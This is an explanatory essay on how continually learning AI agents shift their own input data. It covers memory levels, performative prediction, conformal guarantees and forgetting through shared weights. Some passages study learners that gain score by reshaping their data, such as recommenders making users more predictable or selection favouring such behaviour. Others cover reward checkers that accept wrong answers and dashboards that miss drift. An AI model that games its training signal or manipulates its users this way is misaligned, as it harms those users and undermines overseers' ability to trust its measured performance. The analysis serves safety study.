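# Endogenous distribution shift in learning agents: why an AI that keeps updating is a different agent over time

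## What it means for an agent to keep learning while it is in use

Endogenous distribution shift is a change that an AI system causes in the situations it meets, through its behaviour or through the updates that alter it. It matters most for systems that keep learning after release. Developers have usually trained a system, tested it, and then released it with its internals fixed, so the tests describe the system that customers use. Continual learning means lasting change to a system from its experience in use, so tests run in January no longer fully describe the system at work in June. The system's work may also have changed by then, partly because of how it behaved in between.

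Suppose a firm gives its staff an office assistant that runs on a large language model. The assistant reads mail, keeps calendars, drafts replies and sends files. Real products come close to this. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* describes a line of always-on agents that OpenAI presented on September 29, 2026. According to the article, they work in their own cloud computers, learn from user feedback and carry context from a ChatGPT conversation over to Slack.

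The assistant's *weights* are the numbers in its neural network that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour. They give it a *policy*, a rule that turns what the assistant observes into actions. When a manager writes "send the budget to Maria", the policy assigns some probability to sending the file at once, some to asking which Maria, and some to declining. A *snapshot* is the assistant at one moment, with its weights and stored notes fixed, so it has one fixed policy. *Reward* is the score the training procedure gives an action, for example 1 if the manager accepts the result without correcting it and 0 if not. Reinforcement learning shifts the weights so that actions which scored well become more probable. If managers find clarifying questions tiresome and dismiss them, those questions score 0, and by June the assistant asks fewer of them.

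The *distribution* of the assistant's inputs is how often each kind of request arrives. In January, nearly all requests concern colleagues inside the firm, but by June a good share concern suppliers and clients. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a change in how often a system receives each kind of input compared with its training or testing.

Textbook reinforcement learning doesn't fit this setting well, because it aims to find the best policy and treats learning as finished once the agent has found it. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) list this focus on optimal policies as one of four foundations of the field that they think hinder continual learning. Another is testing in episodes, which are short runs that end and start afresh. Episodes don't suit an assistant working in an office, because its work has no final state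 at which the task is solved.

### Where the learning sits

An agent can keep what it has learned in three places. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) orders them by how long a change in each one lasts.

An agent can retain what it learns during use in three ways. The shortest-lived is within the current session, where earlier turns of the conversation stay in the language model's context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once. If a manager explains in the morning that "the board" means the supervisory board, the assistant gets it right for the rest of the session but has lost the information by the next one. External memory lasts longer. The assistant writes a note ("Maria in finance gets the budget") to a file outside the network and reads it back weeks later. The weights stay the same, but the note changes the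 text in the context window and therefore the assistant's behaviour. In the third case, experience changes the weights themselves, and no separate note is needed.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system by its internal state z, which may include past exchanges, memories and weights. Given an input x, the system draws its output from the probability distribution p(· | z, x). They call a system frozen if z never changes, so that the same input gives the same output probabilities for every user on every day. By this strict standard, even an ordinary chatbot with fixed weights is not frozen within a conversation, because each exchange changes z. They focus mainly on automatic adaptation and leave out one-off retraining by a user and new versions released by the developer.

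Learning within a session and learning through external memory are both in wide commercial use in late 2026. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a first version of what it calls dreaming, a background process that goes through a user's past chats and curates what ChatGPT remembers. Before that, ChatGPT's memories tended to go stale. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (2026) reported in June that a new memory architecture that updates memories over time was reaching paying users in the United States, with free users to follow within weeks. Anthropic gave the same name to a feature for developers who run agents on its Claude models. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, it builds a new memory store from an existing one and up to 100 past sessions, removing duplicates and outdated entries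 and leaving the old store intact. In May 2026, Anthropic's dreaming feature was a research preview and the underlying memory feature was in public beta.

Anthropic returned to the subject in November with *The components of agent memory* (2026), which draws the boundary of "agent memory" where Pacchiardi and colleagues draw their middle level. According to the summary in 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), the term excludes changes to the weights, learning within a single conversation, and the compression of a long conversation into a summary. An incident from Anthropic's tests shows how much an agent's behaviour can still change within that boundary. 杨 (2026) recounts in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* that Claude, while playing a Pokémon game, wrote down the wrong position for a building. It then relied on the note, repeatedly fell into the same trap and made no progress until a dreaming run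 compared the note with the original session log and rewrote it. Changes to the note altered what the agent did, while its weights stayed the same throughout.

For general-purpose models, learning in the weights during use is still mostly research. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares current systems to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but relies on notebooks because he can't form new ones. It identifies no frontier model that learns in its weights this way, and Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe such learning as an area of active research. The essay's two main candidates, Titans and Hope, come from the same research group at Google. Titans adds a memory module that takes a small training step on its own weights whenever the text it is reading is surprising by a certain measure. Hope extends the idea to a chain of blocks that update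 at different speeds, so that faster blocks pick up new material and slower ones can consolidate it. The experiments were small by the standards of commercial models. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion. Cost is another obstacle, because providers save money by running many users' requests through one shared set of weights, and they lose that saving if the weights differ from user to user.

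Narrow systems are further along in learning during use. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual-learning feature that MVTec Software sells for industrial image recognition. The largest exception to the general pattern is in programming tools, where Cursor uses user interactions to update the weights of its coding model in cycles of about five hours. Cursor's engineers run the cycle and check each version before release, so this is closer to releasing new versions very often than to a model that rewrites itself, though at several versions a day the difference matters less to users than it once did.

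Most commercial experience with continual learning in general-purpose assistants therefore comes from systems that save notes, while much of the theory is about systems that update their weights. The difference matters for safety because a person can open a memory file, read the entry about Maria and delete it, but nobody can do the same with a change spread over billions of weights.

### Shift from outside and shift from within

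Some changes in the assistant's inputs would have happened regardless of what it did. For example, a new tax rule prompts a wave of questions about receipts, or the firm opens a branch abroad. Such shift is *exogenous*. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a program that predicts car crashes and was trained on summer data, but is then used in snow. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) provides an industrial example, using maintenance data from Bosch on 25 product configurations over five years. The models have to learn each new configuration without losing their accuracy on older ones still in production. Methods designed for continual learning cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent compared with the alternatives, which included plain retraining on the new data. The weights in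 such a system keep changing, but the prediction model does not influence which products Bosch makes.

In the office example, staff gave the assistant supplier mail because it had done well on internal mail. The assistant's own performance led to the change in its inputs, so the shift is *endogenous*. One name for this is "auto-induced distributional shift", which Krueger and colleagues coined for an algorithm that changes the distribution of its own inputs. They also apply an older distinction between covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes, and concept shift, where the right answer to the same input changes. The arrival of supplier mail is covariate shift. Concept shift may follow once staff have grown used to the assistant, if "send it over" comes to mean "send it without showing me first".

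In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) use the term "endogenous non-stationarity". Non-stationarity means that the process generating the data changes over time. Their definition is narrower than Krueger's because it requires other agents (people, institutions or other algorithms) to adapt to the system after its deployment. An assistant that refiles a firm's documents and later searches its own folders has changed its inputs in Krueger's sense, even though no other agent has adapted to it. A third term, "performative prediction", which Trivedi and colleagues trace to Perdomo and others (2020), covers predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. Their example is an election forecast that alters turnout.

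*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) offers a broader classification, which sorts learning problems by the scope of the non-stationarity and by what drives it. Pacchiardi and colleagues add a detail about the driver that fits modern agents well. The surroundings may react to the system's output, as the staff did, but an agent may also choose its next input directly when it decides which tool to call or which file to open.

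Endogenous shift is not in itself a fault. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm. If it works, drivers brake and avoid the crashes it warned of, so the data change in the way everyone wanted. Problems arise when developers assume that the system does not affect the source of its data. Trivedi and colleagues call this assumption exogeneity and find it throughout the usual methods of machine learning. Developers make it, for example, when they test a system on data collected before its release.

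### Splitting a change in the failure rate

Two things have now changed in the office, the assistant and its work, and a single count of failures mixes them up. To separate them, let F(w, D) stand for the share of requests that go wrong when a system with weights w meets inputs with distribution D. (For an assistant that learns through notes, w can stand for the whole snapshot, memory included.) Let "wrong" mean that a file reaches someone who should not have it. Write w₀ and D₀ for the weights and inputs of January, and w₁ and D₁ for those of June. The total change splits exactly into two parts:

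F(w₁, D₁) − F(w₀, D₀) = [F(w₀, D₁) − F(w₀, D₀)] + [F(w₁, D₁) − F(w₀, D₁)]

The first bracket holds the weights at their January values and changes only the inputs. The second holds the inputs at those of June and changes only the weights. With invented numbers:

| | Old inputs (internal mail) | New inputs (supplier and client mail) |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 1% | 3% |
| Updated weights | 1% | 6% |

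The failure rate rose from 1 to 6 percent. Two of those five percentage points come from the new inputs and three from the new weights.

A simple explanation for such a table would be that the updated assistant asks fewer questions. This would do no harm inside the firm, because most staff are allowed to see most files anyway. With outsiders, the questions had been catching half of the errors, so the error rate would double without them.

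Suppose that the firm's safety officer, aware that the assistant has been learning, reruns the January test on the updated system. About ten of 1,000 internal requests fail, as before. Testing 100,000 requests would not help, because the updated system does fail on 1 percent of internal requests. Testing the January snapshot on supplier mail would give a failure rate of 3 percent, half the true rate of 6 percent. The officer would find the true rate only by testing the current snapshot on current inputs.

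The split's weakness is that it depends on the order of the steps. If the weights change first, while the inputs stay the same, the figure stays at 1 percent, so all five points are attributed to the inputs and none to the weights. Neither order is the correct one. A fuller account separates three effects: two points come from new inputs alone, none from new weights alone, and three appear only when both have changed. Rerunning an old test cannot detect those last three points, because it uses only the old inputs.

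Because the shift is endogenous, the 3 percent may not be the failure rate the firm would have seen had it frozen the assistant in January. A frozen assistant would have kept asking its tiresome questions, and staff might never have trusted it with supplier mail. In that case the inputs would have stayed near D₀ and the failure rate near 1 percent, so the two percentage points attributed to "new inputs" in the formula would also be an indirect effect of the updates.

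### One agent or a succession of agents

Whether the June assistant is the same agent as the January one depends on what "agent" means, and both common uses of the word are legitimate. In the first, an agent is a fixed policy, so every update that changes the policy produces a different agent. By this definition, the firm has used many agents under one name, and the January test covered only the first of them.

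The second use comes from *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines an agent as a function λ that assigns probabilities for the next action to every possible history, where a history is the full sequence of actions and observations so far. The function never changes. The agent's behavior can seem to change because the same function is applied to a longer history.

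A second construction, which includes the weights, starts with a set of base agents, such as all the policies that one neural network can express, one for each setting of its weights. A learning rule σ uses the history h to select a base agent, σ(h), which then chooses the action, so λ(h) = σ(h)(h). Training by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in the direction that improves the score, is one such rule. Abel and colleagues prove that any agent can be described as switching among base agents like this, in infinitely many ways. Some agents settle permanently on one base agent in at least some possible histories. Continual learning agents are those that never do so in any history they could actually reach.

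Abel and colleagues compare two learners in a small grid world with ten hidden versions, each with its own layout and rewards. At every step the version has a one in a thousand chance of changing, and the agent is not told when it does. One learner keeps adjusting at a constant rate, while the other adjusts less and less until it stops. Over 250 runs the first earned more on average, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising. No fixed policy can be best in a world like that, and by their definition a problem counts as continual reinforcement learning only if all the best agents keep switching policies forever.

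Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the chosen collection of base agents. For example, an assistant may have fixed weights but learn through notes. If each base agent is a setting of the weights together with the ability to read and write notes, the assistant has settled on one base agent and will never switch again. If each base agent is a setting of the weights plus one particular set of notes, the assistant may switch every day. A developer who says the model is not learning and a user who says it is can both be right if they have different base agents in mind.

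On this second view the assistant is one agent from January to June, and the release test has a different defect because it sampled the function only on short histories. If the test ran to 50 exchanges and the assistant handles 200 a day, its history is 25,000 exchanges long after 125 working days, and nobody has observed what the function assigns to histories of that length. Nobody could check them all, because the number of possible histories multiplies with every exchange. Abel and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide, for an arbitrary agent and environment, whether the agent ever settles. They leave open the possibility that useful special cases are decidable, and a real assistant with a known update method might be one.

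The two views differ on how many agents there are, but on both, the January result does not extend to June without further argument. Someone who thinks of the agent as a fixed policy will want to test each new snapshot before it goes into service, while someone who thinks of it as a learning rule will want to run the whole learning process through long simulated histories before release and see how the agent changes. The second approach is roughly the trajectory evaluation that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose.

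## How a learning system changes the data it learns from

An assistant that learns from use repeats four steps. Suppose the office assistant now drafts replies to clients. First, it writes short drafts. Second, staff send most of them unedited, and clients who get brisk replies begin to write brisk messages. Third, the log of these exchanges becomes training data, in which an unedited draft counts as a success. Fourth, the update makes short drafts more probable. The new version then starts the next round with terser mail than the old version received.

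The assistant's own choices create gaps in the log. When it sends a short reply, there is no record of what the client would have written after a longer one. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives lending as an example. A bank's lending rule determines who receives credit, and therefore whose defaults the bank can observe when it retrains the rule.

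People can also change in ways that make their feedback less reliable. Trivedi and colleagues describe a hypothetical radiology department where doctors seldom read scans unaided. The doctors lose the skill, catch fewer of the system's errors and confirm more of its suggestions, and the system learns from those confirmations. The log shows rising agreement whether the system has improved or the doctors have stopped catching its mistakes. Institutions and other algorithms can adapt too. A personnel department may rework its hiring procedure around a screening tool, and pricing programs may learn against one another.

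### Data as a function of the deployed model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides the standard mathematics of this loop. In its opening example of a performative prediction, a bank estimates that an applicant has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary supervised learning assumes a fixed distribution D. A model has parameters θ (its weights), a loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly it does on an example z, and training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over D. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution that results when the model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining fits the next model to the data that the current one produced:

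θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if it is still the best fit to the data after its use has changed them, so retraining on the changed data returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point whenever ε < γ/β. The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes. If the parameters of two models are a distance of 1 apart, the data distributions they produce differ by at most ε in earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The *smoothness* constant β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. The *strong convexity* constant γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward, so a larger γ means a better-defined lowest point.

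Changing the model by a distance d shifts the data by at most εd. That shift changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point then moves by at most βεd/γ. Two models that were d apart are therefore at most (εβ/γ)d apart after one round of retraining. If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single model.

### A worked case

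The proofs in the paper's appendix include a case simple enough to do by hand. The model is a single number θ, a prediction of the population mean, and the mean reacts to it: it equals 1 + εθ. One can think of θ as a demand forecast, in thousands of units, that shops use to decide how much stock to put on display. With squared error as the loss, β equals γ, so the condition for convergence becomes ε < 1. The best prediction under squared error is the mean, so each round of retraining sets θₜ₊₁ = 1 + εθₜ. Starting from 0:

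| Sensitivity | Successive predictions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | tends to 2 |
| ε = 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | grows without limit |
| ε = 1.2 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | grows ever faster |

At ε = 0.5, each retraining halves the remaining distance to 2. At ε = 1, no stable point exists, because no number equals itself plus one. At ε = 1.2, the stable point is −5, but retraining moves the model away from it unless the model starts exactly there.

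Feedback can also work against the prediction, as when the collision alarm makes drivers brake. If the mean is 1 − 0.5θ, the predictions go 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and settle near 0.67. Whether retraining converges here depends on the size of the reaction, while the sign determines whether the predictions climb steadily or swing back and forth.

In a deployed system, the shift is harder to detect when the predictions converge. At ε = 0.5, the prediction misses the mean by 1, 0.5 and 0.25 in the first three rounds, and the error keeps shrinking towards zero. Meanwhile, the population mean moves from 1 towards a stable point of 2. Low error therefore doesn't show that the population has stayed the same. To detect the shift, whoever monitors the system needs a record of the mean from before deployment, or a comparison group that the forecasts never reached.

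Here the stable prediction also has the lowest possible loss once each prediction's own effect is counted. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable prediction and the lowest-loss prediction can differ. The chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, where X is +1 or −1, and the model predicts ½ + θX. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ = ε = 0.2 and X = +1, the stable model predicts heads with 75 percent probability, and heads come up 75 percent of the time. The lowest-loss model predicts 83 percent, and heads come up about 77 percent of the time. Its forecast is less accurate about the odds, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. The two models are close when feedback is weak,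 and Perdomo and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between them.

They also simulated a lender using data on about 18,000 real loan applicants, who could adjust three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky. In a smaller version with two features, retraining settled near the lowest-loss model when applicants reacted weakly and oscillated when they reacted strongly. The applicants' records were real, but the researchers chose the formula for their reactions.

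### Where the conditions fail

The three conditions are demanding, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any one of them fails. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than ½ and 0 otherwise. This would happen in a town that vaccinates only when the forecast of an outbreak is high enough. Forecasting no outbreak would lead to one, and forecasting an outbreak would prevent it, so retraining would alternate between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such abrupt changes in outcome are common in practice, because people often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

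A threshold causes a jump when many people share the same prediction, as the whole town does in the outbreak example. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, go further and treat every thresholded decision as a source of jumps, which seems too strong. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's lending example, the bank approves everyone above a cutoff score, and moving the cutoff slightly changes the decision only for the few applicants near it. The sensitivity is then at most λB, where λ is the effect of receiving a loan on the chance of repayment and B is the greatest density of applicants at any score.

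Even without jumps, strong feedback makes stable points hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding one becomes "PPAD-hard" once the factor εβ/γ is slightly above 1. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems, which include computing Nash equilibria. The paper also shows that an algorithm that works by retraining can need exponentially many rounds.

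Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the developer draw a model at random from a mixture each time the system makes a prediction. A mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the data that the mixture produced. Near-stable mixtures always exist for convex losses, however the population reacts. In the outbreak example, the system can predict 0.49 half the time and 0.5 the other half. Its average squared error is about 0.255, and no single prediction could get below 0.25 on the resulting data. The mixture is therefore nearly stable, but its forecasts are no more useful than a coin toss.

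Their method needs far fewer deployments than earlier ones, which matters to a company that can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The number still grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and they prove that at high accuracy the worst cases require nearly that many. This is manageable for a credit score with ten inputs but not for a network with billions of weights. They also show that when εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the models in a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture gives a single stable model. This is consistent with the runaway at ε = 1 in the worked case because their parameters come from a bounded set. If predictions can't exceed 10, retraining raises the prediction to 10 and stops there, even though the population mean is then 11, so the model is stable only because of the limit.

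The 2020 theorem also does not cover language models, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. Another problem is that two networks with very different weights can make the same predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this by making the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights. This is closer to how people react, since clients read the drafts and never see the weights.

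Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model produces the same data whenever it is in use. In the office, this would mean that restoring the January assistant in June brings back January's mail, but the clients have picked up new habits since then. Trivedi and colleagues propose definitions that allow for such habits. They write P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that situation s turns into s′ after action a. Endogenous non-stationarity means that other agents adapt to a deployed policy π and thereby change these probabilities or the reward signal. The same draft to the same client then gets a different answer in June than in January. Their "train-test-deploy gap" is the systematic difference between a policy's performance on historical data and its performance on data that include responses to the policy.

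Trivedi and colleagues also argue that optimisation can undermine itself, because the harder a system exploits a pattern in old data, the more reason others have to break the pattern. This is plausible for fraud detection, where fraudsters lose when the system succeeds. It doesn't hold in general, since in the demand example the population moves towards the forecast and the error disappears. Their position paper has no experiments that measure how common each kind of feedback is.

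### Incentives to shift one's own data

Retraining in Perdomo's sense shifts the data as a side effect, because each round takes the current data as given. Training could also favour some versions of a model because they shift the data to their own advantage, as the exaggerating coin model does. Krueger and colleagues studied this possibility in 2020. If a company scores a recommender on how well it predicts clicks, the recommender can reach the same score by becoming better at prediction, as the company intended, or by making its users more predictable.

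Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would raise the learner's score. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner that, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise, it is *hidden* from that learner. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. The coin model's incentive to exaggerate is present throughout, but ordinary retraining hides it by treating the data as fixed. A learner that is too small or has trained too briefly may not pursue a revealed incentive, so good behaviour is weak evidence that the incentive is hidden. The researchers therefore built two "unit tests" so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

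In the supervised test, a learner predicts two random quantities that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second quantity removes all variation from the first one at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and reduces the next step's error by the first quantity's whole variance. A learner fails to the extent that it accepts the extra error now to reduce the error later.

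The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting now earns the agent ½ more reward than cooperating, whatever it did last time. Over a long run, though, constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −½. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to count only its immediate reward, so it should defect. Cooperating counts as failure here because the agent gives up reward now to improve the situation it will meet next.

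Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20 percent with copies from the best-scoring 20 percent. This selection could reward behavior that each learner's own training ignored. With large populations and frequent replacement, learners often failed, even though each one still trained on the same short-sighted objective.

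Part of the explanation is that selection is based on results over a longer period. But failures also appeared with selection after every step, so there must be another cause. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperation because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago, and so receives the better rewards in the table's bottom row. To check both explanations, they tried an outer learning procedure that summed rewards over a set number of steps, and it produced failures only when that number was greater than one. They also tried Q-learning, which estimates what each action earns, without selection. It failed in 10 of 30 runs from a specially chosen starting point, but always learned to defect from an ordinary one.

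Their proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. When a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours cooperation. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection at every step, where cooperation still reached 20 percent. Context swapping also eliminated every Q-learning failure.

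A third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in that kind of article, and readers who liked the top item became more likely to return. The recommender was a small neural network, and population-based training selected for accuracy among 20 copies. Over 20 trials, recommenders trained with selection became accurate sooner than those without it, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Selection was associated with more shift than ordinary training only when recommenders were right more than 60 percent of the time. Below that level, it was associated with less.

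Context swapping, which moves recommenders between copies of the site, failed in this simulation. It slowed learning when there was no selection, and it made no significant difference to the shift when there was. Each copy had developed its own readership, so a recommender that moved to another copy served people with different interests. Context swapping depends on the environments being interchangeable, and real groups of users do not stay that way for long.

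These are early results from very small systems. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number, and the news site had the feedback built in, so that experiment could show only that selection strengthens it. It is unclear whether anyone has since run the unit tests on a large language model. However, a company that tries several versions on live users and keeps the one with the best figures a week later is also selecting on delayed results, even if each version trained only on immediate ones. Krueger and colleagues' experiments give a reason to check such procedures for the same effect, but they don't show how large it would be.

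### Guarantees that other agents' reactions undo

More recent experiments instead test whether a statistical guarantee still holds after the environment reacts to a system that relies on it. The guarantee usually comes from *conformal prediction*. A developer measures a model's errors on a calibration sample and chooses a margin wide enough to contain, say, 90 percent of them. New outcomes will then fall inside the margin at least 90 percent of the time, provided they come from the same process as the sample.

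*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) tests how a system's actions change its data, using simulated vehicles whose paths cross. Each vehicle predicts where the others will go and keeps a distance that depends on a margin for prediction error. The margin is calibrated on drives in which no vehicle kept such a distance. Once one does, the others steer differently and the prediction errors change, so a margin calibrated only once can be too narrow or too wide. With three vehicles and a target of at most 10 percent of positions outside the margin, 40.4 percent fell outside it. With two vehicles and a target of 15 percent, only 0.3 percent did, because the margin was far too wide, and vehicles sometimes blocked each other.

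Their remedy is to collect new drives under the new behaviour, recalibrate, and repeat until the margin stops changing. When they also retrained the predictor each time, the miss rate with three vehicles fell to 7.1 percent and there were no collisions in the test runs. Recalibration without retraining gave 11 percent, slightly over the target. Its margins appeared to settle after four rounds but began to move again when the researchers ran it for longer. Their proof of convergence needs the same kind of condition as Perdomo's, that the margin's sensitivity to the data times the data's sensitivity to the margin is below 1. A margin that has stopped changing for a round or two doesn't show that this condition holds.

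Mahrous and Di Pietro calculate how much data a guarantee at the stable point requires, using a sensitivity L that limits how much the probability of any event can change when the predictor changes. If L is below 1, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/(1 − L)², which is about four times the usual amount at L = 0.5 and a hundred times at L = 0.9. In the worked case, where the mean is a + Lθ, the stable prediction is a/(1 − L), so an error of 0.01 in estimating a becomes an error of 0.02 at L = 0.5 and 0.1 at L = 0.9. Statistical error falls only with the square root of the sample size, so offsetting a tenfold magnification takes a hundred times the data.

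Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if L is 1 or more, no method with a finite sample can guarantee both correct coverage and informative predictions in every environment of that kind. A particular environment may still be benign, but the developer has no general way to tell from the data. They conclude that the remedy is to weaken the feedback, since collecting more data won't help. In their simulation based on real credit records, the coverage of margins calibrated on old data fell well below the 90 percent target as applicants reacted more strongly. Recalibrating after repeated retraining kept coverage close to 90 percent but made the margins much wider.

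All of this concerns systems that settle down. For systems that keep moving, Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, asks how well performance so far predicts performance at the next step. She adds up the movement of the data over T steps into a budget C_T, which counts both outside change and change due to the learner's own actions. The expected gap between past and next performance is then at most of the order of

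T^(−1/2) + C_T/T

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate, and the second is the average movement per step. If the average movement is 0.05, then ignoring constant factors, the sampling term is 0.01 after 10,000 steps and 0.001 after a million, but the second term is still 0.05. Zaichyk proves a matching lower bound for one class of problems, so in the worst case more data cannot reduce the error below a certain level.

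The budget counts the length of the path the data takes, not its distance from the start. Retraining that alternates between two models forever uses up budget in every round, even though the data never moves far. Zaichyk also shows that a monitor that receives only a summary of the data can never register more movement than took place, and may register much less. In the office, a dashboard that tracks the number of client messages could stay flat while their content changes completely.

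## How an update changes an agent's plans when its goals stay the same

Training the assistant on this week's mail also changes how it handles kinds of mail that didn't arrive this week. The same weights process every message, so a training step that corrects the reply to one request also changes some replies to other requests.

A short formula gives the approximate size of the side effect. Let f(x) be one of the network's outputs for an input x, such as the score for asking a question before sending a file. The gradient ∇f(x) is a list with one entry per weight, which records how fast the output would change if that weight moved a little. A training step on x moves the weights by α · δ · ∇f(x), where α is the step size and δ is the size and direction of the correction. For any other input x̄, the output then changes by about

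α · δ · [∇f(x̄) · ∇f(x)]

The bracket multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the outputs for two inputs depend on separate weights, this sum is zero, so a small training step on one input doesn't change the output for the other. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, derive this formula for reinforcement learning and use the word *churn* for output changes on inputs outside the training batch.

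Suppose the assistant's score for asking is w₁ if the message requests a file, plus w₂ if the sender is an outsider. The gradient is then (1, 0) for a colleague who wants a file, (1, 1) for a supplier who wants a file and (0, 1) for a supplier who wants a meeting. A manager dismisses a question about a colleague's file request, so δ is −1. With a step size of 0.1, the score for asking falls by 0.1 when a colleague wants a file, and by the same amount when a supplier wants one, although the batch contained no supplier mail. The score stays the same when a supplier wants a meeting. This is how training on internal mail alone could have led the assistant to stop questioning outsiders.

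With two weights and a linear score, the formula is exact. In a deep network, the gradients change as the weights move, so the formula holds only for small steps. Nobody can tell from reading two messages how much their gradients overlap in such a network.

### Interference and forgetting

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities or habits when a network trains on something new. The same formula describes it if we replace outputs with losses. A step on a new task B changes the loss L on an old task A by about −α · [∇L_A · ∇L_B], so the step improves performance on A if the dot product is positive and worsens it if the dot product is negative. One step does little damage, but the damage accumulates when the data contain only B, because no steps on A correct it.

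*Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* points out that a network that forgets when it learns two tasks in sequence can typically do well on both if it trains on them together, so limited capacity is usually not the cause of forgetting.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives an example of how fast the loss can be. A coding model had to judge whether programs were correct or buggy, and at first it labelled 80 percent of the correct ones as correct. During reinforcement learning on buggy programs alone, that share fell to 42 percent after 10 steps, 2 percent after 20 and zero after 30. By then the model labelled every buggy program as buggy, so it would have scored perfectly on a test of only buggy programs.

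The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that forgetting is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Developers train language models in several stages on very different data, which would not work if each stage erased the one before. Wider networks forget less, partly because their gradients for different tasks overlap less, and pretraining reduces forgetting further. The essay also cites evidence that networks often retain old knowledge internally, so retraining the output layers can restore the old performance. This helps a developer who notices the loss, but it makes little difference to a user whose assistant has stopped asking before it sends files.

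*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) isolates the role of shared weights. The experiment trained models using a checker that accepted certain wrong answers as well as the right one. It kept the rate of false acceptance fixed and varied how many prompts had the same accepted wrong answer. Training made a wrong answer more likely when many prompts shared it and less likely when few did. Because the prompts share weights, training on a prompt where the checker accepts a wrong answer also raises that answer's probability on other prompts, while training on a prompt where the checker rejects it lowers that probability. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model.

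Other measurements on language models are less clear-cut. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) tested whether some problems stay unlearned because the gradients from wrong attempts cancel those from right ones. It found little such interference, either within a problem or across the batch. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), the gradients for mathematics and question answering were nearly at right angles throughout joint training, so their dot product was close to zero, but performance in mathematics later dropped. The paper suggests that the interference may occur in particular parts of the network. An average can also hide effects of opposite sign on individual problems.

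*Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) measured results instead of gradients, sampling 50 answers to each question from each of six model variants. When a model was trained on reasoning and tool use together, the two mostly interfered with each other, mainly on questions that either skill alone could solve. A small average overlap between gradients is therefore weak evidence that an update has not weakened a particular safeguard.

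### How often the preferred action flips

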